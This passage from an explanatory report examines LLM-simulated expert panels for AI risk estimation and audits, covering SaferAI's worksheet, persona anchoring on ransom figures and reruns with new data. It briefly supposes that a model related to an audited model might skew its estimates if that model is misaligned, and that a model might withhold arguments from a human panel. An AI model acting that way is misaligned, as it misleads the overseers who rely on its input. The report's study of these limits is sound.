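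SaferAI argues that simulated experts need only match human forecasters, because they are much faster and cheaper. It also expects their forecasting to improve as models become more capable. Jackson and colleagues would not rule out simulated experts altogether over the circularity problem, since human experts are so scarce, but they want rigorous validation, a variety of methods and human oversight. They add that policymakers may trust human experts more even when models forecast equally well. Lorenz and Fritz point out that the lack of a true value to check estimates against is a limitation of all expert elicitation.

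This defence is persuasive when the alternative is no estimate at all, as when SaferAI needed thousands of estimates, far more than its human experts could provide. The defence is weaker for audits, where a human panel can answer the shortest useful list of questions. Matching human accuracy on average is also too low a standard. Unlike a human expert's errors, those of a language model related to the audited model might depend on whether the audited model is misaligned.

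### Work that simulated experts can still do

Simulated experts are more useful for jobs in which people can check the output before it affects the estimate, such as testing the wording of questions. In SaferAI's worksheet, ransomware victims who pay lose $550,000 on average, and 30% of victims pay. When Lorenz and Fritz asked about the size of the ransom, four of the five personas on each model started from $165,000, the average across all successful attacks, including those in which the victim paid nothing. SaferAI's human experts had used $550,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona started close to $550,000.

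The misunderstanding was visible only in the longer reasoning Claude Opus 4.1 produced before answering, not in its written reasons. Its one persona that read the question as intended first answered $575,000, then dropped to $275,000 after the mediator reported that one estimate was notably higher than the rest. Organisers who test questions this way should therefore read the full reasoning and focus mostly on the first round. For the sample question about audits, a trial run might show that personas disagree about whether a report's request for another week of tests counts as a recommendation to delay release.

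Organisers can also use language models to look for arguments that the panel has missed. After the human experts give their first private estimates, the organisers could ask models from several developers why the true number might be much higher or lower. The facilitator would pass on any sound arguments for the panel to discuss. One might be that the three-stage breakdown of an audit left out the fact that auditors sometimes recommend delay for the wrong reason. The experts can judge such an argument on its merits, regardless of its source. If a model withheld an argument, the panel would be no worse off than if nobody had asked the model, provided nobody treated its list as complete.

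Simulated panels are easy to rerun, so they could help organisers decide when to reconvene the human panel. Lorenz and Fritz reran an elicitation about ice sheets using GPT-5.1, and its median estimates fell by 11% to 28% when they added observations made after the original study. If a new auditing result moved a simulated panel's estimate that far, the organisers could bring forward the next human elicitation, keeping the existing human estimate in the risk model until then. A small movement would be a poor reason to postpone a scheduled update, because the simulation may not have accounted for the result's importance.
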